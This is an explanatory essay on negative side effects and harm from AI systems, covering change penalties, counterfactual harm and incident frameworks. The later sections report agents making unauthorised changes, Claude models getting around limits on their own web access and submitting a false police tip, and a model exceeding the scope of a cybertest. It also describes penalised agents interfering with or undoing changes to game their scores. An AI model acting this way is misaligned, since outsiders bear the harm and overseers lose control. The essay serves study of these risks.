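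The excuse is better when the side effect is unavoidable, for instance when every road to the destination has puddles and the car already drives through them slowly. Saisubramanian and colleagues observe that users may accept a system as it is once they learn that its side effects are unavoidable. But the user here is the passenger, who stays dry, and nobody has asked whether the pedestrian accepts being splashed.

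The video service is harder to judge. Its owner can claim that it aims to increase viewing hours, not compulsive viewing. A critic will reply that the company is paid for compulsive hours too, which makes the harm a means to its profit. Philosophers have never agreed on how to distinguish a side effect from a means when the two are so closely connected.

Foresight also doesn't require certainty. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, point out that the company was testing an unfinished product on public roads, so everyone involved expected failures of some kind. Managers could review operators' behaviour after a drive but rarely did, and federal investigators criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture". Nobody intended the death, but Walzer's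 condition still counts against the company because it foresaw the kind of failure and did little to guard against it.

### How an objective comes to leave things out

Much of the vocabulary in the technical study of side effects comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). At the time, public discussion of AI accidents was largely about hypothetical machines far more intelligent than people. Amodei and his colleagues wanted problems that researchers could work on with existing methods, and the first of the five they chose was avoiding negative side effects.

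They were thinking mainly of reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Suppose a designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the shortest path. By rewarding only the box's movement, the designer has in effect treated the vase as unimportant, because breaking it doesn't lower the reward. If going through the vase is even slightly faster, training will favour that route.

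The designer could subtract points for breaking the vase. But the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every kind of damage in advance. According to Amodei and colleagues, the designer really wants something like doing the task subject to common-sense constraints, but common sense is hard to write as a reward function.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests that one general remedy might work for many tasks, since knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is there to paint or to clean. It also predicts that most side effects will be bad, because people have already arranged their surroundings more or less as they like them, and a random change will probably make things worse. This is plausible for an office with a vase in it, but less so for anyone the existing arrangement serves badly, such as a wheelchair user in a building full of steps.

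### A penalty for changing things

The remedy that researchers have studied most is a general penalty for change. In the version that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives at each step

*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *β* · *d*(*s*ₜ₊₁; *s*′ₜ₊₁)

Here *r* is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, a complete description of the surroundings at one moment. The state marked with a prime is the baseline that the designer uses for comparison. The function *d* measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and *β* is a weight that the designer sets.

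A small example shows the effect of the weight *β*. Suppose delivering the box earns 10 points and each step subtracts 1. The short route takes four steps and breaks the vase, for a task reward of 6. The detour takes six steps and leaves the vase intact, for a task reward of 4. Standing still earns nothing. Suppose also that, over the whole trip, a broken vase adds 1 to the distance from the baseline and a moved box adds 0.5. The short route then scores 6 − 1.5*β* and the detour scores 4 − 0.5*β*.

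| Weight *β* | Short route, vase broken | Detour, vase intact | Standing still | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | Breaks the vase |
| 1 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0 | Breaks the vase |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 | Goes round |
| 10 | −9 | −1 | 0 | Does nothing |

The robot's behaviour changes at *β* = 2, because the detour takes two extra steps and saves one vase. Above *β* = 8 the robot is useless, because the penalty for even moving the box exceeds what it gains from the delivery. A designer who picks a weight is therefore deciding how many extra steps the vase is worth, and the vase's owner might have picked a different weight. The owner might also object that a cheap glass vase and an heirloom both count as 1.

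Krakovna and colleagues add the case of a robot that has to make an omelette. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase, so a flat ban on irreversible changes would rule out omelettes. With a penalty, the robot can still break the eggs if the reward for the omelette is large enough. But the formula doesn't include anyone's intentions. Broken eggs and broken vases both count as change, and the only difference is whether the reward outweighs the penalty. The penalty therefore includes double effect's condition about proportion but not its conditions about intention.

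### Why the baseline matters

The obvious baseline is the state of the room when the robot started. This works if only the robot changes anything. Krakovna and colleagues showed how it can fail otherwise, using a simple simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and the robot only has to cross the room. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the robot avoids a penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Researchers call this interference. Amodei and colleagues had predicted it two years earlier, warning that an agent with this baseline would resist every source of change, including other people.

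A better baseline is what would have happened if the robot had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot has no reason to interfere. But suppose the robot's task is to rescue a vase from a belt that will carry it over the edge. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so the robot incurs a penalty for as long as the vase stays whole. After collecting its reward for the rescue, the robot can improve its score by putting the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

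Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each state with what would have happened if the robot had skipped only its last action. The robot is penalized once for each change, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by undoing a rescue. But this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the next step, and by the time it falls, the fall is part of the baseline. The calculation has to run forward both with and without the action, with the robot idle afterwards in each case, and compare what happens to the vase.

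Doing nothing is also hard to define. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot carrying a heavy box, whose most dangerous option could be to stop suddenly.

The distance *d* raises similar problems. If it measures only whether the robot could still get back to the baseline, one broken vase gives the maximum penalty and ninety-nine more add nothing. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability instead, which is the average loss in the robot's ability to reach each possible state:

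*d* = average over all states *x* of max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

*R* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily the robot can get from one state to another. In Krakovna and colleagues' small simulated worlds, combining this measure with the skipped-action baseline avoided interference and offsetting, and penalized larger damage more. But the penalty doesn't add up damage as a person would. In a room where the only thing that varies is which vases are broken, breaking one vase puts half of all possible arrangements out of reach, and breaking a second raises that to three quarters. Breaking the tenth adds less than a thousandth to the penalty, though its owner would not consider the loss so minor. Krakovna and colleagues present their design as a bare minimum, and say there may be bad incentives that they haven't considered.

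### Seven properties of a side effect

The vase example illustrates only one kind of side effect. Saisubramanian and colleagues sort negative side effects by seven properties. Most of the examples in the table are adapted from theirs.

| Property | Range | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | A car that misses a construction worker's hand signals is at the critical end |
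| Reversibility | Reversible or not | Someone can repaint a marked wall, but a broken vase stays broken |
| Avoidability | Avoidable or not | Every road to the destination has puddles |
| Frequency | Common or rare | A robot pushing a box dirties rugs often only where there are many rugs |
| Stochasticity | Certain or a matter of chance | A robot that slips scratches the wall one time in five |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | The robot's camera picks up the scratch |
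| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or not | Seagulls stop the car, while splashing doesn't |

A system can observe an effect without recognising it as bad. For example, a robot's camera may record a scratch the robot has made, but its software may have no rule that marks scratches as undesirable. Effects that don't interfere with the task are usually harder to find before release, because testing the task won't reveal them.

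These properties help in choosing a remedy. A safety-critical effect calls for taking the system out of service and redesigning it. Saisubramanian and colleagues suspect that most side effects are less serious, and that a system could adapt to them while it keeps running. One of their methods gives the agent a limited allowance for doing its task less well. If the fastest trip takes 20 minutes and the allowance is 10 per cent, the car may spend up to 22 minutes on a route with fewer puddles. Nobody has to quantify the harm of a wet coat, but the task still comes first, so the method is unsuitable where lives are at stake. Research has covered some kinds of side effect more than others. Eight of the ten methods that the survey compares assume that the same action always has the same side effect.

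None of the seven properties identifies who bears the effect. "Severity" comes closest, but the same effect can be more severe for one person than another. A splash is trivial to the passenger but may ruin the pedestrian's job interview. The survey relies mostly on users for feedback about what they will tolerate. Users can also rearrange the surroundings, for instance by moving the vase before the robot arrives. That is reasonable at home, but a pedestrian can't remove a puddle before a car drives through it.

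### Costs passed to outsiders

Raji and Dobbe think that Amodei and colleagues' framework assumes too much goodwill, because it treats a side effect as something the designer overlooked. They say that in practice, the people who control a system may know that what benefits them harms others, and go ahead because those others have less money and influence.

One of Raji and Dobbe's cases is the Netflix Prize. In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by its subscribers, with the names removed, and offered a million dollars for a better way of predicting ratings. Researchers showed they could identify some subscribers by matching the data with public film reviews. A class action followed, and Netflix cancelled a planned second contest. Raji and Dobbe stress that American law protects records of what people watch unusually well, and they doubt that Netflix would have been as willing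 to compromise without that protection. They mention screen addiction among young people as a harm that brings less legal risk and has had little influence on companies' decisions.

Raji and Dobbe also object that side effects come from building a system as well as from what the finished system does. Poorly paid workers label the training data, some of it violent or otherwise disturbing. Facial recognition requires millions of faces, often collected without permission, and training large models uses enough electricity to affect the climate. They call these harms of production.

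Amodei and colleagues partly anticipated the first objection. They described avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding externalities, the economists' term for costs that fall on people outside a transaction, and added that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. But the remedy they discussed at most length was a penalty in the agent's reward, and it is doubtful that such a penalty could account for the externalities Raji and Dobbe have in mind.

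Engineers could include some of these harms by adding pedestrians' clothes to the car's description of the world, or by counting the electricity that each action uses. But harms of production are over before the agent takes its first action. With any of the three baselines, the labelling has already been done in both the actual world and the comparison world, so the distance between them doesn't include it. If engineers added 20 units of distance for the labellers' distress to the example with the box anyway, at a weight of 3, every option would lose 60 points, including standing still. The robot would still go round the vase, because a penalty that is the same for every option doesn't change which one scores best.

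The company could apply the same arithmetic to its own decision whether to build the robot, where the labellers would make a difference. But it would also choose the weight, and a company that knowingly accepts harm to outsiders will choose a low one. People at Netflix, not the recommendation system, decided to release the company's data, and a lawsuit made doing so again more expensive. Raji and Dobbe's objection therefore holds for harms of production and for harms that a company knowingly accepts. It is weaker against penalties used as Amodei and colleagues intended, for damage that nobody had thought of.

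### Measuring side effects in language-model agents

Most agents now in use are built on language models, which companies train on very large amounts of text and then connect to tools for running commands, sending email or filling in web forms. The user states the objective in ordinary sentences instead of a reward function. Those sentences leave out as much as the robot's reward for moving the box did, but the model may fill in some of what is missing because it has learned from so much human writing. Two benchmarks from late 2026 tested how well models do this.

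*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write shell scripts, short programs that manage files and settings on a computer. The researchers started with ordinary tasks, each with a test for success. A language model then slightly reworded each task and wrote a second, hidden test for one particular kind of damage. In one task, the user asks for a script that appends one file to another without adding the same text twice if it is run again. The agent achieves this by emptying the file that the text came from, which the user never asked it to change.

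Four agents completed 95.1 per cent of the 150 tasks on average, but only 37.0 per cent without the damage. The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 44.7 per cent without it. The results show that checking only whether an agent completed its task can miss damage entirely, and that stronger agents did damage on many of the same tasks as weaker ones. They don't show how often agents do damage in everyday work, because Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which a weaker agent had already done it. Human reviewers also judged four of a sample of 25 tasks invalid.

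*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) covers office work with email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes that the user has authorised, and any other change counts as collateral damage:

collateral damage = changes made − changes authorised

Eleven models attempted 201 tasks each, and 15.2 per cent of the runs included at least one unauthorised change. The rate was 38.8 per cent on tasks where the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked what the user meant. For example, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan" when Alice has sent two with that subject, and the agent forwards one without asking. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8 per cent included an unauthorised change. This is somewhat inflated because the ambiguous tasks set no goal that a run could fail, and on the other 156 tasks the figure was 4.1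 per cent. Those tasks also contain deliberate traps, so neither figure is an estimate of the rate in everyday use.

Models with similar success rates differed widely in how often they made unauthorised changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 5.5 per cent of its runs and Qwen 3.5 Plus in 25.9 per cent. Requiring confirmation cut the rate of unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 per cent for three models, but it also reduced how often they achieved the user's goal by 13 to 17 percentage points. Raising *β* involves much the same trade-off.

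The benchmarks also differ in what they compare. Chen and colleagues examine only the final state of the computer, so an agent that opens a private folder to everyone and then closes it again passes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* checks every change along the way and would count both of these. But it measures whether changes were permitted, not whether they were harmful, so an agent that answers a customer and also leaves a note on the related internal ticket without permission has caused collateral damage, even if its colleagues are glad of the note.

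In both benchmarks, a result counts as unwanted if it goes beyond what the user asked for or would expect. Effects on outsiders are covered only by a separate count of unauthorised changes visible outside the workspace, such as a reply to the wrong customer. Such changes occurred in 7.6 per cent of the office runs.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

Agents with access to the live internet have already affected outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models ran commands on servers, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that websites had restricted, and got around limits on their own web access. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

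The best-known case began on 18 July, in a test where Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page, run for the Philadelphia police, described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page gave no description of a suspect.

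Whether this was a side effect depends on what "unwanted" means. The model's task was to make up tasks and do them, so filling in the form was arguably part of the objective. But Anthropic hadn't intended it, and the police didn't welcome it. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". As with the vase, a list of forbidden things leaves out whatever the designer didn't think of.

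Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of the other cases to a different cause, "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. A more complete list of prohibitions might not have helped in those cases, because Claude went past a restriction that already existed.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 in a cybersecurity exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, a standard practice it has since ended, and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public models were off. Some effect on outsiders was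 foreseeable with a capable model and an open connection, whatever the testers intended.

The false tip did little damage because the police website marked it as spam and no investigator received it. Detectives could have spent days on it if the filter had let it through, so the small impact owed more to luck than to the test's design. The police found the tip only after Anthropic told them about it in October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to tell them.

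## Tangible and intangible harm

Harm is a setback to the interests of a person, a group, an organisation or the environment. Some unwelcome side effects are too slight to count as harm. A passenger whose self-driving car stops for a seagull would rather keep moving, but few people would say the wait harmed her unless it made her miss something important.

Harm is fairly easy to recognise when a robot breaks someone's arm, but harder to recognise when a program refuses someone a loan. Nothing visible happens to the applicant, she may have had no right to the money, and nobody knows how she would have fared with it.

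### Comparing what happened with what would have happened

On the most widely accepted account of harm, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off without it. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account because it compares her actual situation with one that never occurred.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turned this account into a formula that software could use. It begins with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A second treatment cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Both treatments therefore have the same survival rate, 80 per cent. Doctors prefer the first because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it, while the second kills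 one in five of the patients who would have recovered untreated.

The formula for the harm that an action *a* does, when it leads to outcome *y*, is

*h*(*a*, *y*) = average over *y*′ of max(*U*(*ā*, *y*′) − *U*(*a*, *y*), 0)

*U* is the person's utility, a number for how well off she is. *ā* is the default action that the modeller chooses for comparison, and *y*′ is an outcome it might have led to. The average gives more weight to more probable outcomes. Because of the "max", only outcomes in which she would have been better off count towards harm. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

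Suppose a credit-scoring program refuses a woman a loan for a delivery van. With the loan, she would have had an 80 per cent chance of ending up €3,000 better off and a 20 per cent chance of defaulting and ending up €5,000 worse off. Without it, she stays where she is. If the default action is to lend, then

expected harm of refusing = 0.8 × €3,000 = €2,400

expected benefit of refusing = 0.2 × €5,000 = €1,000

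The refusal leaves her €1,400 worse off on average. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. A program that uses only this difference would treat a refusal with €2,400 of harm and €1,000 of benefit the same as one with €1,400 of harm and no benefit.

These figures are hard to obtain. A bank has outcome statistics only for people who got loans, so if it refuses everyone with a low score, it never learns how many of them would have repaid. Richens and colleagues therefore require a causal model, a set of equations describing how outcomes depend on actions and circumstances.

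### Choosing the comparison

The €2,400 also depends on treating lending as the default. A bank that simply ignored the application would leave the woman without a loan too, so compared with doing nothing, no refusal ever harms an applicant. Other comparisons give other figures:

| What the bank would otherwise have done | Expected harm of the refusal |
|---|---|
| Lent her the money | €2,400 |
| Passed her file to an officer who approves six in ten such applicants, regardless of whether they would repay | €1,440 |
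| Passed her file to an officer who would also have refused | €0 |
| Ignored the application | €0 |

The default can also change what a cautious program decides about the same applicant. Richens and colleagues call an agent harm-averse if it maximises *U* − *λh*, where *λ* is a weight set by the designer. The term *λh* resembles the penalty for change in the vase example, except that it counts harm to a person instead of distance from a baseline. Suppose *λ* is 2 and the default is to lend. Refusing scores 0 − 2 × 2,400 = −4,800, lending scores its average gain of 1,400, and the program lends. If the default is to refuse, lending can do harm, because one time in five it costs the woman €5,000. Lending then scores 1,400 − 2 × 1,000 = −600, refusing scores 0, and the program refuses.

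The method works better when the default is uncontroversial, as it usually is in drug trials. Richens and colleagues used a model of how patients respond to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole to compare each dose with no drug. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90 per cent and the improvement in symptoms by only 2 per cent.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* that comparing an action with a default can miss harm completely. A doctor might follow clinical guidelines and prescribe a medicine that causes a rare allergic reaction far worse than the patient's illness. The doctor has harmed the patient, though blamelessly. But if following the guidelines is the default, the doctor's action is the same as the default, so the formula gives zero harm.

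The same problem arises with AI systems. Beckers and colleagues describe a program that reads brain scans more accurately than humans do overall, but misses an operable tumour in one patient, who dies. His family compares his death with what would have happened if a human had read the scan. The hospital replies that using the program is the best policy and that only outcomes possible under that policy are relevant. A bank could likewise argue that its scoring program never harms anyone, because it runs the program by default.

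Engineers can build the family's comparison into a system in advance. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024), a system that advises an expert does harm in a given case only if the expert would have been right without it. The designer sets a limit on the expected harm, such as one case in a hundred, and looks for settings that keep the system below it.

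### Harming and failing to benefit

Another standard difficulty is that the counterfactual account counts too much as harm. Beckers and colleagues retell an example in which Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on the counterfactual account Batman has harmed him. Most people would say that Batman merely failed to benefit him.

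Beckers and colleagues deal with this by using a default level of utility instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome leaves her below the default level.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so his default is to go without them, and Batman doesn't harm him by keeping them. But if Robin had caddied for Batman for years and received new clubs every season, he would have a reason to expect them, and Batman would harm him by keeping them. Similarly, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, whose income depends on tips, but not one in a European country where nobody expects them.

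Whether the bank harms the applicant by refusing the loan therefore depends on what she could reasonably expect. If nobody is entitled to a loan, the bank only failed to benefit her. If the bank regularly lends to people with the same income and history, she has reason to expect a loan too, and the refusal puts her below the default.

The second condition also covers cases in which something else would have caused the same loss. Suppose the scoring program refuses the applicant on Monday, and a fraud filter would otherwise have refused her on Tuesday. On the simple account, the program didn't harm her, since she wouldn't have got the loan anyway, and neither did the filter, which never ran. Beckers and colleagues instead hold fixed the fact that the filter didn't refuse her, and ask what would have happened without Monday's refusal. She would have got the loan, so the program caused her loss.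 They reason the same way about a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before a rebel group would have killed everyone in it.

The definition still leaves room for disputes. In another of their examples, a self-driving car is eight seconds away from hitting a stationary car. An alert would give its driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over, which is too long, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Beckers and colleagues conclude that the car harmed Bob but didn't "strictly" harm him, because staying on course would have injured him much more severely. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he would have steered round the obstacle in time. If he is right, and if alerting him counts as an option even though the manufacturer left it out of the system's design, the car strictly harmed him.

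Richens and colleagues reply that this definition sometimes counts harmless actions as harmful, and that it can be computed only for the simplest models. The philosopher Ben Bradley calls the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and would replace it with better-behaved notions rather than repair it. He may be right that no single definition fits every case. But much of the disagreement about the loan disappears once each side says what it is comparing the refusal with, and a claim that an AI system harmed someone is incomplete without that comparison.

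### The CSET framework

Researchers who compile databases of AI incidents can't build a causal model for every newspaper report. They need rules that two people can apply to the same report and get the same answer. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, set out such rules for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, after about a year of classifying reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection. In their framework, an AI harm has four elements:

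1. an entity, such as a person, a company, a place or the natural environment, that experienced
2. a harm event or a harm issue, which has
3. a direct link to the behaviour of
4. an AI system.

The third element is a counterfactual test. The harm must be one that wouldn't have occurred without the AI system's behaviour, though the system needn't be the only cause. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff hadn't applied its brakes after maintenance. CSET doesn't count this as AI harm, but it does count the fatal Uber crash of 2018, because the car's software was slow to recognise a pedestrian. Applied strictly, the test would also exclude a scoring program's refusal of an applicant whom a fraud filter would have refused a day later anyway.

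CSET lets users of its framework define what counts as an AI system. In its own work, it excluded fixed formulas, such as one that hospitals used for decades to estimate kidney function. That formula contained an adjustment for race that underestimated the risk to Black patients. The formula did a great deal of harm, but CSET's definition would not classify that harm as AI harm.

The framework divides harm into two types. Tangible harm is material, so a third party can observe it, verify it afterwards and say definitely whether it happened. People generally can't observe intangible harm directly, although they may see the event that caused it and some of the consequences. Hoffmann and Frase compare a broken arm with the harm to a child who sees a violent video. Someone in the room might see the video and the child's tears, but the harm could occur without any tears, and it would be hard to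 verify a week later.

| | Tangible | Intangible |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested categories | Harm to physical health or safety; financial loss; damage to property, infrastructure or the environment | Detrimental content; bias and differential treatment; violations of human or civil rights; harm to democratic norms; loss of privacy |
| Possible additions | Lost time | Psychological harm; damage to reputation |

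Both types can be actual or potential. A harm event is a case in which harm definitely occurred, and a harm issue is one in which it didn't but reasonably could have. A near-miss is an especially urgent harm issue, in which only luck or an unusual intervention prevented the harm. Hoffmann and Frase illustrate this with a self-driving car that can't detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle:

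- The car runs the light and injures a pedestrian. This is a harm event.
- The car runs the light and the pedestrian jumps out of the way at the last second. This is a near-miss.
- The car runs the light and nobody is near the junction. This is a harm issue, because the same failure could plausibly injure someone later.

The car's software fails in the same way in all three cases. An engineer should want to know about each of them, though newspapers would probably report only the first.

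CSET used these distinctions only for tangible harm because its researchers found the boundary between an event and an issue too unclear for intangible harm, and news reports rarely had enough detail to tell them apart. Annotators also disagreed more often about whether intangible harm had happened, while they were most consistent about deaths. In October 2020, a Scottish football club broadcast a match with an AI-powered camera designed to follow the ball, but the camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and missed much of the play. Some people would call this a disappointment for the fans, and others would say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress and therefore harm.

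### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Hoffmann and Frase use a Dutch case to show how tangible and intangible harm can occur together. In 2018, reporters revealed that the country's tax authority had used software to predict who might be committing welfare fraud. The software wrongly flagged thousands of families for cheating on childcare benefits. The authority stopped their payments, and thousands of households fell into debt. According to Hoffmann and Frase, the software flagged immigrant families disproportionately because it treated a second nationality as a high-risk factor.

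The debts are a financial loss, a tangible harm that anyone with access to a family's accounts could verify. The use of nationality is an intangible harm, in the category of differential treatment. In CSET's own version of the framework, a tangible harm must affect someone whom researchers could in principle identify, such as a family that lost its payments. An intangible harm requires only a description of the affected group, here people with a second nationality.

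Tangible and intangible harm don't always affect the same people. A wrongly accused family with only Dutch nationality went into debt, although its nationality hadn't raised its risk score. A family with two nationalities may have received a higher score because of them, but if no official acted on it, the family lost no money and probably never knew about the score.

It isn't obvious that the model harmed that family. If utility covers only money and peace of mind, the family was as well off as it would have been with a lower score, so under the counterfactual account it wasn't harmed. Someone who thinks the model did harm the family can count equal treatment by the state as part of how well off a person is, or can say that the tax authority wronged the family without harming it. CSET's framework lists differential treatment as a harm in its own right, so its users don't have to choose between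 these views. That suits a database but doesn't settle the philosophical question.

To show that the nationality factor caused a tangible harm, such as a particular family's debt, someone would have to know whether the model would have flagged the family without that factor. This is easier to test with software than with most causes of harm, because an investigator with access to the model could run the same file again with the nationality changed. It would be harder to find out what the officials would then have done.

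### Distress, medical bills and lost time

In CSET's framework, a harm is either tangible or intangible, not both, but one can lead to the other. If psychological harm leads someone to pay for treatment, the distress would count as an intangible harm and the financial loss as a separate, tangible one.

This keeps the categories separate, but it means that a count of tangible harms would partly measure who can afford treatment and who pays for it. If two people suffer the same distress after someone uses AI to put their faces into pornographic videos, and only one can afford a therapist, only that person has suffered a tangible harm, although the other is probably worse off. In a country where the state pays for therapy, neither patient has a bill, and the financial loss falls on the health service.

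Physical injuries can also involve both kinds of harm. Hoffmann and Frase classify a broken arm as tangible and pain as intangible. An X-ray shows the fracture, but the pain is a large part of why a broken arm is bad. When the pedestrian jumps clear of the car, the event is a near-miss because she isn't injured. But if she is afraid to cross a road for the next six months, it has harmed her psychologically.

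Lost time is also hard to classify. Hoffmann and Frase suggest that a vehicle depot using AI to schedule repairs could count delays as tangible harm. Delays often cost money, but they can also leave a vehicle unavailable when someone needs it. The football fans also lost time, but few people would call that loss material.

### Rights violations beside physical injury

Other bodies have drawn up definitions of harm for official use, and most of them list rights violations beside injury without first dividing harm by tangibility. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, wrote one for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. They define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to any of four harms:

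- injury or harm to health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

If an event could plausibly lead to one of these but hasn't, it is an AI hazard, a term that also covers near-misses.

The OECD definition classifies several harms differently from CSET. It counts psychological harm as harm to health and puts hate speech and disinformation under rights. Damage to a person's reputation is a rights violation, while damage to a company's reputation is harm to property. The definition itself doesn't divide harms by tangibility, but an annex lists tangibility as one of eleven dimensions of harm that Perset and Aranda drew from more than 30 existing frameworks. They list it separately from whether the harm can be quantified, which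 makes sense because the two don't always coincide. Investigators can count the patients whose privacy was violated by a leak of medical records, though privacy is intangible, while the damage an oil spill does to a marsh is tangible but hard to quantify.

The EU's AI Act uses a similar list of four harms to define a "serious incident", which the provider of a high-risk system must report to the authorities. High-risk systems include credit-scoring programs that can deny people loans. The four harms are death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act doesn't use the word "serious" for the last of these.

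Read literally, the AI Act would make a single discriminatory refusal reportable, like a death. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) instead limits reports of rights breaches to those that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, such as a scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. Without this limit, authorities could receive too many reports that need no action. As a result, one person's loss of rights usually isn't reportable, although one death is. The draft gives a loan refused because of a mistaken credit score as an example of indirect causation, but a single refusal would probably not meet the draft's own threshold.

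Providers must report large-scale rights violations sooner than deaths. A provider normally has up to 15 days to report a serious incident, and 10 days if someone has died. If the incident is also a "widespread infringement", which involves harm to people's collective interests across several member states, the limit is two days. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted a text that postpones the obligations on stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (*Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026).

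The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive has a narrower purpose, which is to set out when people can claim compensation for damage from a defective product without proving fault. It treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The damage must be death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological damage), damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use for professional purposes. Privacy infringements and discrimination don't by themselves create liability under the directive, although victims can still sue under other laws. Purely economic loss doesn't either, so the directive wouldn't help the woman who was refused a loan, even though CSET would call her loss tangible.

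The table applies each scheme to five cases. Its entries are inferences from the definitions, assuming a high-risk system for the AI Act and a defective product for the directive.

| Case | CSET | OECD | Serious incident under the AI Act, on the draft guidance | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warehouse robot breaks a worker's arm | Tangible | Injury | Yes | Covered |
| Software that monitors staff drives a worker into a depression, which a doctor diagnoses | Intangible | Harm to health | Yes, if it impairs daily life | Covered |
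| A scoring error costs one applicant a loan | Tangible | Harm to property | Probably not | Not by itself |
| A scoring program marks down everyone from certain districts | Intangible | Rights violation | Yes | Not by itself |
| A hospital's system exposes one patient's records | Intangible | Rights violation | Probably not | Not by itself |

The distinction between tangible and intangible harm doesn't match any of the legal distinctions. CSET's framework, for example, groups depression with discrimination and loss of privacy, while the OECD definition and both EU laws group it with physical injuries such as a broken arm. In the two laws, this depends largely on a diagnosis, because a diagnosis gives a court or regulator something that a third party can check.

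### Rating severity in MIT's incident tracker

CSET planned to add measures of severity and spread to its framework, but found them especially difficult to design for intangible harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* now rates the severity of incidents in the AI Incident Database. It gives each incident one of five levels, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", in each of 13 categories of harm. Ten categories are based on CSET's, and the three new ones are psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and epistemic harm, which roughly means damage to people's ability to know what is true.

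A language model reads the reports on each incident and assigns the levels, so it can cover far more incidents than human annotators could. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* puts the total at 1,600. CSET's annotators, who worked in pairs, classified nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 before they stopped.

The tracker's developers report that the model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but they say they haven't yet completed a systematic validation study. Even if the result holds up, it is less reassuring for intangible harm than for tangible harm, because human annotators disagree more about intangible harm, and a model that matches them would be about as inconsistent as they are.

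The "negligible" level also needs careful interpretation, because it includes incidents with no reported harm of the relevant kind. An incident may be rated negligible for psychological harm because nobody suffered any, or because journalists didn't ask about it.

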